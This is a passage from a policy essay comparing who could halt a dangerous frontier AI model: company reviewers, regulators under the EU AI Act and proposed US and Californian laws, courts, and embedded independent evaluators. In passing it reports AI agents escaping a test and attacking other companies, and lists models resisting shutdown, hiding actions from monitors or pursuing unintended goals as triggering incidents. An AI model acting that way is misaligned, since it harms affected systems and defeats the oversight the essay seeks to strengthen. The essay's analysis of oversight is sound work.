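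Employees can be a faster check. Anthropic gives the unredacted report to at least 200 of them, lets staff report violations of the policy anonymously, and sends complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer to at least one board member. An executive would find it hard to hide a serious warning from so many colleagues. But the company still controls their jobs and the resources for testing. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) recounts a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains.

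A company could also change how many people must agree to a halt. Suppose two senior employees review each warning independently, and each misses 20 per cent of real dangers and reacts to 10 per cent of false alarms.

| Rule | Real dangers missed | Needless halts, as a share of false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 20% | 10% |
| Both must agree to halt | 36% | 1% |
| Either can halt | 4% | 19% |

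If a short suspension would do little harm compared with the harm it might prevent, it makes sense to let either reviewer order one and to require both to approve a restart. OpenAI's 30-minute rule similarly favours stopping, but its deployment framework leaves the final decision to the chief executive unless the board intervenes. The calculation also assumes that the two reviewers make mistakes independently. If both own shares in the company and fear losing the same customer, they may miss the same dangers, and a second reviewer will help much less than the table suggests.

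A company could reduce that problem by giving one of the two votes to someone who owns no shares in it and whom the chief executive cannot fire. It could also record every serious warning that did not lead to a halt and the reasons for not halting, then send the record to the board within a day, so that directors learn of decisions that would otherwise go unrecorded.

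## Giving public authorities the power to halt

Even a company with good internal checks can usually keep a dangerous model running, because few laws let anyone overrule it. A government order can bind a company that disagrees. Several governments have written limited powers of this kind into law, and American politicians are arguing about how much evidence an official should need before using one.

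### Why a public authority should decide

Most of the people a frontier model endangers never agreed to the risk. Someone whose drinking water comes from a threatened waterworks has no contract with the developer and no subscription to cancel. Because she can vote, a public authority gives her an indirect say in whether to halt the model. The authority can also consider losses that the developer does not bear.

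Only a government can make every developer in its territory halt at once, so that none keeps a model running merely because its rivals do. A halt order works less well against a foreign developer, because the government can bar it from the domestic market but cannot stop it from serving attackers elsewhere.

Governments may also have evidence that nobody else has. An intelligence agency may know that a particular group is planning an attack, which no test of the model could show. A government can compel several companies to hand over records, while each developer sees only its own users.

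Some evidence suggests that the legal authority to halt an AI system is often missing. In 632 of the incidents Perez studied, a stop was possible in principle but nobody had both the means and the authority for it. Legal or institutional authority was the missing element in 506 of them, though that figure depends heavily on Perez's decision to treat deepfakes and similar content as a legal gap. Among systems that act with little supervision, 30 of 35 cases lacked the technical means instead, although only six of those 30 involved software agents. A law that creates a power to halt therefore also needs to require companies to build and maintain the technical means to comply.

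### Why officials might decide badly

Officials usually know less about a model than its developer does, and may depend on the developer for what they do know. Aviation regulators had this problem in March 2019, when a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia five months after another had crashed in Indonesia. The two accidents killed 346 people. China's regulator grounded the aircraft the next day, and the European Union's followed a day later. The US Federal Aviation Administration first said it saw no basis for grounding the aircraft, then grounded it three days after the crash, when new evidence linked the two accidents.

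The FAA had certified the aircraft and knew it better than the other regulators did, but it had relied on Boeing for much of the certification work. The other regulators had less information but acted sooner because they required less proof. More expertise would help an AI authority, but the authority would still have to decide what to do while the evidence was incomplete.

Officials could also misuse the power by punishing a company that criticises them or protecting a favoured competitor. The Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February 2026 and forced it to suspend its most advanced models in June, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The government disclosed no specific national security finding, so outsiders could not check whether the earlier dispute had led to the suspension.

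Politics can also prevent a justified halt. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that President Trump called the industry's appeals for a slowdown a "conspiracy". In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have required the largest developers to have a way to shut down their models. In September 2026, he asked state agencies to recommend how to require one. AI agents had broken out of tests and attacked other companies since the veto, which was a good reason to reconsider, but he may also have had political reasons, since he is a likely presidential candidate and the public had become alarmed.

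A government's mistakes can also affect more people than a company's. Suppose a false alarm suggests that three rival models share a fault, and anyone who reviews it has a 5 per cent chance of ordering a needless halt. If the three companies decide independently, the chance that all three models go out of service is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. If one authority decides for all three, the chance is 1 in 20, and a halt would leave an emergency call centre that uses one of the models unable to switch to either of the others.

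This is a strong reason for an authority to prefer narrow orders and plan for essential users. It is also a reason to leave developers free to halt their own models. If developers stopped looking for dangers because they expected the authority to find them, one official's mistake could leave every model running.

### Seven instruments out of forty

Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments for three kinds of binding requirement: a public authority's power to order a halt, a private party's duty to carry one out, and a duty to design systems so that they can be halted. Only seven contained any of these: the EU's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese measures, two Korean framework acts and Vietnam's AI law.

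The survey cannot show what share of laws allow a halt, because its forty documents include technical standards and companies' own frameworks, which cannot bind anyone as a statute does. Perez also left out laws on existing activities that now use AI, such as vehicle codes, some of which let officials suspend a self-driving car's authorisation.

The seven laws also differ in what they stop. Only the European and Vietnamese laws and one of the Korean laws provide for interrupting an AI system in operation. The others apply to a service or to someone's right to use a system. California's law, for instance, requires a company to revoke the licence of a business customer that removes the system's ability to label AI-generated content. This may protect people from deception, but it would not help an official stop a model from attacking a waterworks.

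The EU AI Act requires certain high-risk systems to have a "stop" button, but it leaves the button's use to the organisation running the system and the people overseeing it. Perez found only one binding provision, Article 93(1)(c) of the same Act, that applies to the general-purpose models these systems are built on.

### Alert, evaluation and order in the EU

The AI Act comes closer than any other current law to separating the finding from the decision to halt. Its relevant articles mainly cover general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable models, whose failures could cause widespread harm to public health, safety or the economy.

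Under Article 90 of the EU AI Act, a scientific panel of independent experts can send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises frontier AI models. The panel needs reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, and must state the facts and its reasons. The panel cannot order a halt, and the Commission can investigate without waiting for an alert.

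Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk or, if the developer's documents are insufficient, to check whether the developer is obeying the Act. The Office must first consult a board of representatives from the member states. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation.

Under Article 93, the Commission can request that the developer reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. Before the Commission makes a request, the AI Office may open a dialogue with the developer, and the Commission can make any safety commitments the developer offers legally binding. Although Article 93 uses the word "request", Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a developer that fails to comply up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million,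 whichever is higher. Three per cent of turnover is about eleven days' revenue, so a company with a very profitable model might choose to pay the fine rather than comply.

In the waterworks case, the panel could report that the model can break into control software used across Europe. The AI Office would repeat the attack, and the Commission would decide whether to require a block on the add-on. If only one city used the software, the Commission might conclude that the risk did not reach EU level and leave the matter to national authorities.

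The separation is weaker than it looks, because the AI Office belongs to the Commission. Officials who want to avoid a dispute with a large company, or who want to be seen acting, may influence colleagues who are still testing the model. The Commission can also appoint members of the panel that raised the alert to carry out the evaluation. It could make its findings more trustworthy by having independent scientists review a written assessment before any decision, as the American committee on chemical regulation proposed in 1983.

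The Act is also unclear about how much evidence a halt requires. The Commission can demand measures to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The clause on restriction, withdrawal and recall omits this condition and requires only that the measure be necessary and appropriate. Read literally, the Act requires less evidence for the more drastic measure. A court would probably expect more, since EU law requires measures to be proportionate, but a developer cannot tell in advance what evidence would be enough.

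Developers normally have at least ten working days to respond before the Commission imposes a measure. In an urgent case, the Commission can act first and hear the developer as soon as possible afterwards. The developer can challenge the decision in the EU's courts, but the measure stays in force during the case unless a judge suspends it.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, the amendments postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models are separate from those duties and kept their original starting date of 2 August 2026. These powers are so new that there is little practice to judge them by.

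### Three American proposals

The United States has no comparable federal law. The most direct attempt to create one is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917; U.S. Congress, 2026), which would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a halt. A Democrat and a Republican introduced it in the House of Representatives on 23 July. In October, Politico revealed a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. In November, California published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a set of recommendations for new state laws.

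| | AI Kill Switch Act | California's recommendations | Anthropic's draft bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who finds the facts | Homeland Security, which can investigate and demand documents | Companies report incidents, and independent bodies test models | Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department |
| Who orders a halt | Secretary of Homeland Security | The state | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
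| Evidence needed | A serious incident outside testing | An emergency that the company cannot or will not contain | A foreseeable, imminent risk of catastrophe |
| Review | After the order | After the order, which stays in force | The judge considers the case before any order |

#### The AI Kill Switch Act

The bill covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop. These companies would have to be able to cut off particular users, stop the model from producing output, or shut it down. The Secretary would consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, then order action in proportion to the incident. A company that disobeyed could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. A company that earned $20 billion a year from its model would take in nearly three times the maximum penalty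 each day, but the government could also ask a court to enforce the order.

Four kinds of event would count as incidents if they happened outside structured testing. A model might resist an instruction to shut down, hide its actions from a monitor, pursue a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, or behave in an unintended way that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage.

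The last condition greatly limits the Secretary's power. In the waterworks example, the testing institute has shown that an attack works, but its successes would not count because they happened in a test and nobody has yet carried out a real attack. It is also unclear whether a model that does what a malicious user asks is pursuing an unintended goal. Under the bill, the department must consider requiring companies to have gradual responses ready when there is a "credible risk" of an incident, but the Secretary could not order a company to use them until an incident had occurred.

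The bill also leaves unclear whether it covers harm done by agents that escape from a test. The sponsors' text is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. Those agents started inside a structured test but did their damage outside it, so lawyers could argue either way. Congress could remove the doubt by counting any effect on a system that the testers had no permission to access.

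#### California's recommendations

California's proposal would allow an earlier response through a power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong (Jefferson Public Radio, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, 2026).

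The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* reports that the company would be responsible for acting first, and the state would step in only if the company could not or would not contain a grave danger, such as a threat to life or a major cyberattack. A complete shutdown would be a last resort. The order would remain in force while the company challenged it in court.

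Letting the company act first makes good use of its knowledge, but someone has to decide when it has had enough time. If the developer in the waterworks case promised a repair by Friday, the state would need to judge whether this was a reasonable plan or a delay. A short deadline set by law would help, since the company could not extend it by opening negotiations.

The state would also need to know about the danger. CalMatters points out that California's current safety law requires reports only of incidents involving deaths, injuries or an actual catastrophe. The new recommendations would widen that duty and cut the time for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. Al Bayan reports a limit of 24 hours for imminent catastrophic dangers. Under the present law, officials might not learn of a danger until someone has been hurt, but reports of near misses would let them act before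 then.

These are recommendations, and California's legislators could propose bills based on them only after returning to work on 7 December. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has said he will work with them on such bills, according to Al Bayan. A state law could reach many of the leading developers because they are based in California, but a shutdown there would also affect users across the world who have no vote in the state.

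#### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic's draft bill would make a halt hardest to obtain. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, evaluators who found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. Even if the department agreed with them, it would have to ask a federal district judge in Washington, DC, to order a halt. No other federal agency could halt the model's development, deployment or internal use.

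The judge could suspend a model only for a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that the government could do nothing about a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people, or about fraud.

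A threshold based on the size of the harm can also produce odd results when probabilities differ. A model certain to kill 40 people would fall below the threshold. A model with a 1 per cent chance of killing 10,000 would have an expected toll of 100, but a judge might not call a 1 per cent risk foreseeable and imminent. The government might then be unable to halt either model.

The word "imminent" is especially hard to apply to biological weapons. Someone might get crucial help from a model this month and need another year to make the weapon. A judge would have to decide whether the danger became imminent when the model gave the help or only when the attack was near, by which time a halt might achieve nothing. Evaluators could rarely establish whether the danger was imminent, because that depends on what particular people are planning.

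Anthropic had reason to want such protection, since the government had recently forced it to suspend two models. In its objection to the June directive, the company accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a legal process "grounded in technical facts". A judge who publishes reasons would be a safeguard against political misuse. But Anthropic would be subject to the law it was drafting, and a high threshold for halting a model would also protect its revenue.

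The draft would override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. California would depend on such rules for the evidence it needs to use its shutdown power. Anthropic has since called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

CNA reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, in The News International, reports that this competing bill would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models, and that Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced it on the same day as the AI Kill Switch Act. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in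 September that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November.

Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent testing of AI, supports the FRONTIER Act but thinks it would let the government act too late. It wants officials to be able to make companies close gaps in their protections early, rather than "only once a catastrophe is imminent". Officials whose only power is drastic may hesitate to use it, and companies know this. An order to repair a filter within a week is easier to justify than a shutdown, and if the company ignores the order, the authority has better evidence for a stronger measure.

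### Order first or hearing first

The American proposals differ on how much evidence an order requires and on whether anyone independent checks that evidence before the order takes effect. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary act without a hearing, but only after an incident. Anthropic's draft would require a judge's agreement first, but would allow a halt before anyone was harmed. An authority could also be given the power to act quickly on evidence of a future danger, which is closer to what California recommends.

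Whether an authority should suspend a model before or after reviewing a warning depends on what happens during the review. Suppose it receives 100 serious warnings, 20 of them about models that are dangerous. A review takes ten days and always reaches the right answer. Each day of needless suspension does one unit of harm, and each day a dangerous model stays on does 20 units more harm than suspending it would.

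| | Calculation | Total loss during reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend first, then review | 80 needless suspensions × 10 days × 1 | 800 |
| Review first, then suspend | 20 dangerous models × 10 days × 20 | 4,000 |

Suspending first is much better here. If *s* is the share of warnings that are real, the two approaches are equally good when 20*s* = 1 − *s*, which gives *s* = 1/21, or about 4.8 per cent. Above that share, the authority should suspend first.

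But officials may use a power more often if it is easy to use. If they suspended models on weak suspicions, they might act on 1,000 warnings to catch the same 20 dangerous models. The 980 needless suspensions would cost 10 units each, or 9,800 in total, more than twice the cost of waiting for the reviews. An authority that acts first therefore still needs a standard of evidence, even if it is lower than the one a court would apply later.

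The figures also leave out any harm that outlasts a mistaken suspension. Some customers will have left, and an emergency service may have suffered harm that no later ruling can undo. However, a review before the order may fail to stop some dangerous models at all. If a judge required so much proof that only half of the 20 dangerous models were halted, the other ten would keep running long after the ten days were over.

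Review after a halt protects a company only if someone carries it out. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, and the Secretary would have five days to answer. If the Secretary did not answer, the request would fail. The company could also petition a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order, but the bill sets no deadline for the court's decision. A mistaken order could therefore last for months without any official having to defend it to someone independent.

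A law on halting AI models could borrow from the temporary restraining order used in American federal courts. A judge can issue one without hearing the other side when waiting would cause immediate and irreparable harm. The order expires after no more than 14 days unless the judge extends it for good reason or the other side agrees to an extension. The authority could suspend a model at once, but the suspension would lapse unless the authority persuaded a judge within 14 days that the danger justified a longer halt.

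This would put the burden of proof on the authority without making the public wait for protection. It would also limit political misuse, since an official with no good evidence could stop a model for two weeks but not for a year. A two-week halt could still do a lot of damage, for example just before an election, so the law should also forbid repeated orders based on the same evidence. If the evidence were secret, the judge would have to see it even if the company could not.

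### Using the courts that already exist

Governments can ask a court to restrict an AI product without waiting for a new law. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 and requested an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something. Eight more states sued in October. Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* reports allegations that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry.

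A court can grant a preliminary injunction before trial. In federal cases, the party asking for one must show that it is likely to win and likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardship favours it, and that the order is in the public interest. The judge therefore weighs the evidence and the losses on each side, much as a halting authority should. A company that disobeys is in contempt of court, and the judge can keep increasing its fines until it complies.

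The main limitation is that a court needs a breach of the law, not just a danger. Florida's case concerns what OpenAI told the public and how ChatGPT treated its users, so an injunction would probably change the product's design, warnings or availability to children. The case would be a weak basis for halting a model over its hacking ability. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a more relevant lawsuit against OpenAI in November, which Jefferson Public Radio reports seeks to hold the company responsible for cyberattacks by its agents. But that lawsuit also responds to harm that has already happened.

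Courts have stopped AI systems before. Among the 241 incidents in which somebody stopped the system, Perez counted 41 court-ordered stops. Of those 41, 28 were on public-law grounds, such as limits on what government bodies may do. One order led to the suspension of facial recognition in São Paulo's metro stations. But American courts that heard challenges to COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, left it in use. In 2016, Wisconsin's highest court allowed judges to consider its scores at sentencing as long as they received warnings about its limits.

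None of these systems resembled a frontier model with millions of users, and many of the orders came long after the harm began. In the waterworks case, an existing court would be most useful if the waterworks' operator or the state could show that the developer knew about the attack and was breaking a legal duty by leaving the add-on available. A judge could then order the developer to block the add-on within hours. If the developer had broken no law, the judge would have no ground for an order, even if the testing institute's evidence of danger was overwhelming.

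## Giving independent evaluators the power to halt

In the waterworks example, the testing institute can show that an attack works, but it cannot block the add-on while the authority deliberates. Rosenbacke and colleagues want evaluators to have that power. Anthropic and OpenAI have published plans that do not give it to them, much as a clinical trial's monitoring committee can recommend stopping a trial but cannot order it.

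### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. These "embedded evaluators" would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains models and the finished products. Amodei writes that they can check a company's practices "at the level of nuts and bolts" (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*).

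Access to a company's internal systems could reveal things that testing a model from outside cannot. For example, someone with this access might have noticed that Anthropic's biology filters did not run on contractors' conversations, which an outside tester had no way to discover.

Anthropic started with METR. Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as the company's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. The limit on customer data matters for a deployed model because the best evidence of misuse is often in customers' conversations.

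Anthropic is developing three tiers of access.

| Tier | What evaluators can examine | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|
| First, including the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio | Narrowly defined questions | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Second | More internal information | Findings without approval, but with redactions they can publicly dispute |
| Third, used by METR | Roughly what an employee could see | Much the same as the second tier |

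OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised. One assessor, Apollo Research, will have six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could covertly work against their developers. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

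Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture directly for evaluations, and that the two companies already run a joint business group. Non-profit evaluators would use their own funds, which protects their independence but limits how many people they can send.

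Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants them. METR has also disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. These are good reasons not to rely on METR to restrain Anthropic, but weaker reasons not to have it evaluate the company, because a critical report could still give a regulator or Anthropic's board a reason to act.

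Evaluators who can't halt a model themselves depend on someone with that power reading their report in time. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if the findings have little influence on companies' decisions. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends detailed public reports at least every quarter and clear procedures for escalating a concern. The escalation procedures matter more for a halt, since a quarterly report could arrive three months after the evaluators found the danger.

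*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) includes embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation. A law could prevent a company from sending its evaluators away after a bad report, but it would not let them halt a model unless it also gave them that power.

### From evaluator to supervisor

Amodei cites bank supervisors, some of whom work inside the banks they oversee, as a precedent. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that his plan copies the practice of working inside the company but leaves out what makes bank supervision work. A bank cannot stop paying a supervisor whose decision it dislikes, because the money comes from the state or a levy. The supervisor can move from a question to a warning to an order, and the bank knows the sequence in advance. As a last resort, the supervisor can freeze a product, block a dividend or withdraw the bank's licence.

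Rosenbacke and colleagues would turn AI evaluators into supervisors of this kind. The companies would pay into a common fund, and an independent body would use it to pay a team inside each company. The team would take a concern to a named senior manager, then to the company's board, then to the independent body, with a time limit at each step. Someone the company could not dismiss would have the power to stop certain actions.

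Their list covers starting a training run above a set amount of computing power, releasing a model above a set level of capability, and letting autonomous agents operate outside a sandbox (a sealed test environment). Only the last could apply to a model already in use. A supervisor would need a further power to deal with the waterworks attack, such as the power to block a feature once the team had shown that customers could use it for a serious attack.

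Companies could grant these powers by contract before any law required it. New York's banks did something similar before the United States had a central bank. When rumours spread about one of them, their shared clearing house would inspect it and publish the results, and could suspend or expel a bank that did badly. But a contract is weakest when a stop would be most expensive, because the company can withdraw or move the work elsewhere. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept this and think lasting supervision will need a law. They also propose that the power to stop take effect only once a set number of companies have signed, so that the first to sign is not bound alone. Three of the four work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind, which gives them an interest in the idea.

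Credit Suisse is the main counterexample. Switzerland's financial regulator, FINMA, had broad powers over the bank and used many of them. In December 2023, it reported 108 on-site reviews between 2018 and 2022, which identified 382 points that needed action, 113 of them rated high or critical risks. But as Rosenbacke and colleagues point out, FINMA never used its strongest power. The bank collapsed in March 2023, and its rival UBS took it over in a deal reached in one weekend.

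FINMA said afterwards that it needed better tools, including the power to fine banks. FINMA was partly defending its own record, but the claim is plausible. Withdrawing the licence of such a large bank could have caused the crisis that FINMA wanted to prevent, and a supervisor of a widely used AI model might hesitate to halt it for the same reason. Rosenbacke and colleagues want supervisors to record their decisions not to act, and someone else to review those decisions. This would make it harder to put off a decision for years, but supervisors also need measures moderate enough to use.

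Another weakness of the banking comparison is that bank supervisors are public officials who apply measures governments have agreed on, such as how much capital a bank must hold. METR is a private non-profit, and nobody has an equivalent measure for frontier models. Bank supervision therefore supports placing a public authority's inspectors inside AI companies at least as strongly as it supports letting private evaluators halt a model.

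### Why testers might do better without the power

A company has more reason to fight a finding that takes its product out of service. Suppose the institute had to block the add-on whenever the attack succeeded in at least 40 per cent of attempts. The outcome would then depend on the three attempts in which the model obtained a password but ran out of time, because the rate is 30 per cent if they count as failures and 45 per cent if they count as successes. The developer's lawyers would concentrate on those three, and an evaluator who dreaded the dispute might quietly record them as failures. If the institute only reported its findings, it could publish both figures.

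This argument extends to AI a worry raised by the 1983 committee on chemical regulation. The committee worried that the cost of a ban could undermine trust in an assessment, but it did not want a separate organisation for assessors.

Evaluators without the power to halt would still face pressure from companies, because a company has almost as much to lose from a finding as from a halt if everyone expects an authority to act on the finding. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

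In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature when nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Cotra wants the evidence made public so that standards do not rest on opaque judgement. By the same reasoning, a halt based on evaluators' private impressions would be hard to challenge. A halt based on the waterworks attack would be much easier to challenge, because another institute can repeat the attack.

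Evaluators also lack a mandate to weigh benefits against risks. The institute knows how often the attack works, but it has not studied what the emergency call centres would lose, and voters have not authorised it to trade one against the other. Anthropic's proposals also separate testing from the decision to halt. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for qualified independent evaluators and for government power to block dangerous deployments. According to The Decoder, Amodei's accompanying essay proposes that third parties test models in four areas of risk and that a government agency be able to block or pull those it finds unacceptable. Four months later, Anthropic's draft bill would have required the government to persuade a judge first.

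In its June blueprint for a federal law, OpenAI likewise argues that representative government should decide how society manages these risks. Both companies benefit if evaluators cannot stop them, but the argument could still be right.

Legislators could decide in advance which dangers justify the disruption of a halt. For example, they could authorise evaluators to block a feature for a few days after a repeatable attack on an essential service, with an exception for emergency users. The evaluators would then apply a rule that elected people had written. This works for dangers that legislators can foresee, but someone with a broader mandate than the evaluators would have to deal with the rest.

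A company might also give less access to a body that can halt its model. This argument is an inference from companies' incentives, not a particular advocate's stated view, but aviation offers some support for it. In 1975 the US Federal Aviation Administration set up a scheme for pilots to report near misses and their own mistakes. Many pilots did not trust an agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which had no such power, took over collecting the reports the following year.

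Bank supervisors and the European Commission can legally compel a company to open its records. Voluntary evaluators cannot, and they already face restrictions even though they have no power to halt a model. Even employees with a legal duty to answer questions can answer them all truthfully without mentioning the log file that matters. The loss of candour caused by giving evaluators the power to halt would probably do the most damage in interviews with staff, who often know about a problem before anyone has measured it.

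### Testing without a veto

California's SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have the state approve private bodies to check AI models against safety standards, but would not give those bodies the power to halt a model. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent testing, supported the idea. A later version of the bill calls the bodies independent verification organisations. Under the 2025 version, developers could have chosen whether to seek certification, and certifying a model would have given its developer some protection in lawsuits over injury or property damage. A verifier could have withdrawn the certificate if the model no longer met its standards. The bill did not pass that year.

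Withdrawing a certificate would make it more expensive to keep a dangerous model running, but the developer could still do so. In the earlier calculation, a developer that bore a twentieth of the harm would halt once the probability of serious harm reached about 17 per cent. If losing the certificate doubled the developer's share of the harm, the threshold would fall to about 9 per cent, still above the 1 per cent at which the public would want a halt.

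A developer might also look for the most lenient verifier. The usual remedy is for the government to license verifiers and remove those that approve unsafe products. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that a UN scientific panel lists such "regulatory markets" among its options. But to recognise a bad verifier, the government needs some of the expertise it hoped the verifiers would provide.

OpenAI's blueprint would instead have a government body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), do the testing. Khan (2026) examines the proposal in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Companies would have to submit their most capable models to CAISI before release, but CAISI could not block a release, and a company could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Khan concludes that the requirement would bind companies only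 as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up.

Suppose CAISI can evaluate one model at a time, each evaluation takes four weeks, and the deadline is six weeks. If three companies submit models on the same day, CAISI finishes only the first in time, and the other two companies can release their models without a completed evaluation. If companies instead had to wait until CAISI finished, its staff shortage would delay their releases, and they might lobby Congress to fund it properly. But the agency could also hold up releases by working slowly.

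Khan also objects that CAISI would develop its methods with the companies it tests, and that the blueprint never defines "severe risk", a term several of its provisions depend on. Khan suggests that because there are only about five frontier developers, a government evaluator could be faster and more independent than a new market of private assessors. The blueprint covers evaluating models before release, so a danger found later would need a separate procedure.

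### The Davis-Besse reactor

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) faced a similar choice in 2001 about a plant that was already running. That August, it warned operators about cracks in the tubes that carry control rods through the lids of certain reactors. If a tube broke off, the reactor would rapidly lose cooling water. The NRC wanted the most vulnerable plants inspected by 31 December. FirstEnergy, which operated the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, wanted to wait until it refuelled the reactor at the end of March.

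In November, NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down by the end of the year. Their managers did not issue it and let the plant run until 16 February 2002, 47 days past the original deadline, after FirstEnergy agreed to precautions such as running the reactor slightly cooler. In March, workers repairing the lid found that acid from leaking coolant had eaten a cavity about 15 centimetres deep, all the way through the structural steel. Only a steel lining less than a centimetre thick still held in the high-pressure cooling water.

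That year, the NRC's inspector general concluded that a wish to limit FirstEnergy's costs had strongly influenced the decision, and that the agency had in effect demanded absolute proof of danger before it would close a plant. The NRC's chairman rejected this conclusion and said the decision was based on safety.

The staff were right to want an earlier inspection, although they suspected cracks and did not know about the cavity. FirstEnergy had given the NRC misleading accounts of its past inspections, so both the staff and their managers underestimated the danger. If the staff could have ordered a shutdown themselves, they would probably have closed the plant almost seven weeks sooner.

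But the NRC already had both testing and the power to halt, so the case does not show that the two belong in one organisation. The staff who had studied the danger still needed the approval of managers who were also considering the company's losses. An AI authority with its own evaluators could make the same mistake. The NRC also did not set out its full technical reasons until about a year after the decision. If the managers had been required to answer the draft order in writing before letting the plant keep running, they would have had to explain why the staff's evidence was not enough.

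### Short stops and written answers

A food inspector in England can close a restaurant immediately, before going to court, if it poses an imminent risk to health. The closure lapses after three days unless the inspector's local authority has applied to a court to confirm it. If the authority does not apply, or the court finds that there was no such risk, the authority must compensate the owner.

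Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest something similar for AI, a short emergency stop that only the independent body can extend, with a fast appeal. In the waterworks example, the institute could block the add-on as soon as it had repeated the attack, while exempting the call centres. The authority could still take four days to decide, but the waterworks would not be exposed while it did. The stop would have to last longer than the decision normally takes, since a three-day stop would end a day before the decision.

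Compensation for mistaken shutdowns would be harder to copy. A company that earns $20 billion a year from a model takes in about $55 million a day, so a mistaken three-day shutdown could cost it about $164 million in revenue. No non-profit evaluator could pay that, but public funds could cover it. Alternatively, the law could limit evaluators to blocking single features and require publication of how often the authority overturned their stops.

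If a stop lapses automatically, an official who would rather not confront the company can avoid responsibility by letting the deadline pass, and the dangerous feature returns without anyone having defended it. Requiring the official to answer the finding in writing would prevent this. American transport law, for example, requires the Secretary of Transportation to respond within 90 days to each recommendation that the National Transportation Safety Board addresses to the department, and to explain any refusal.

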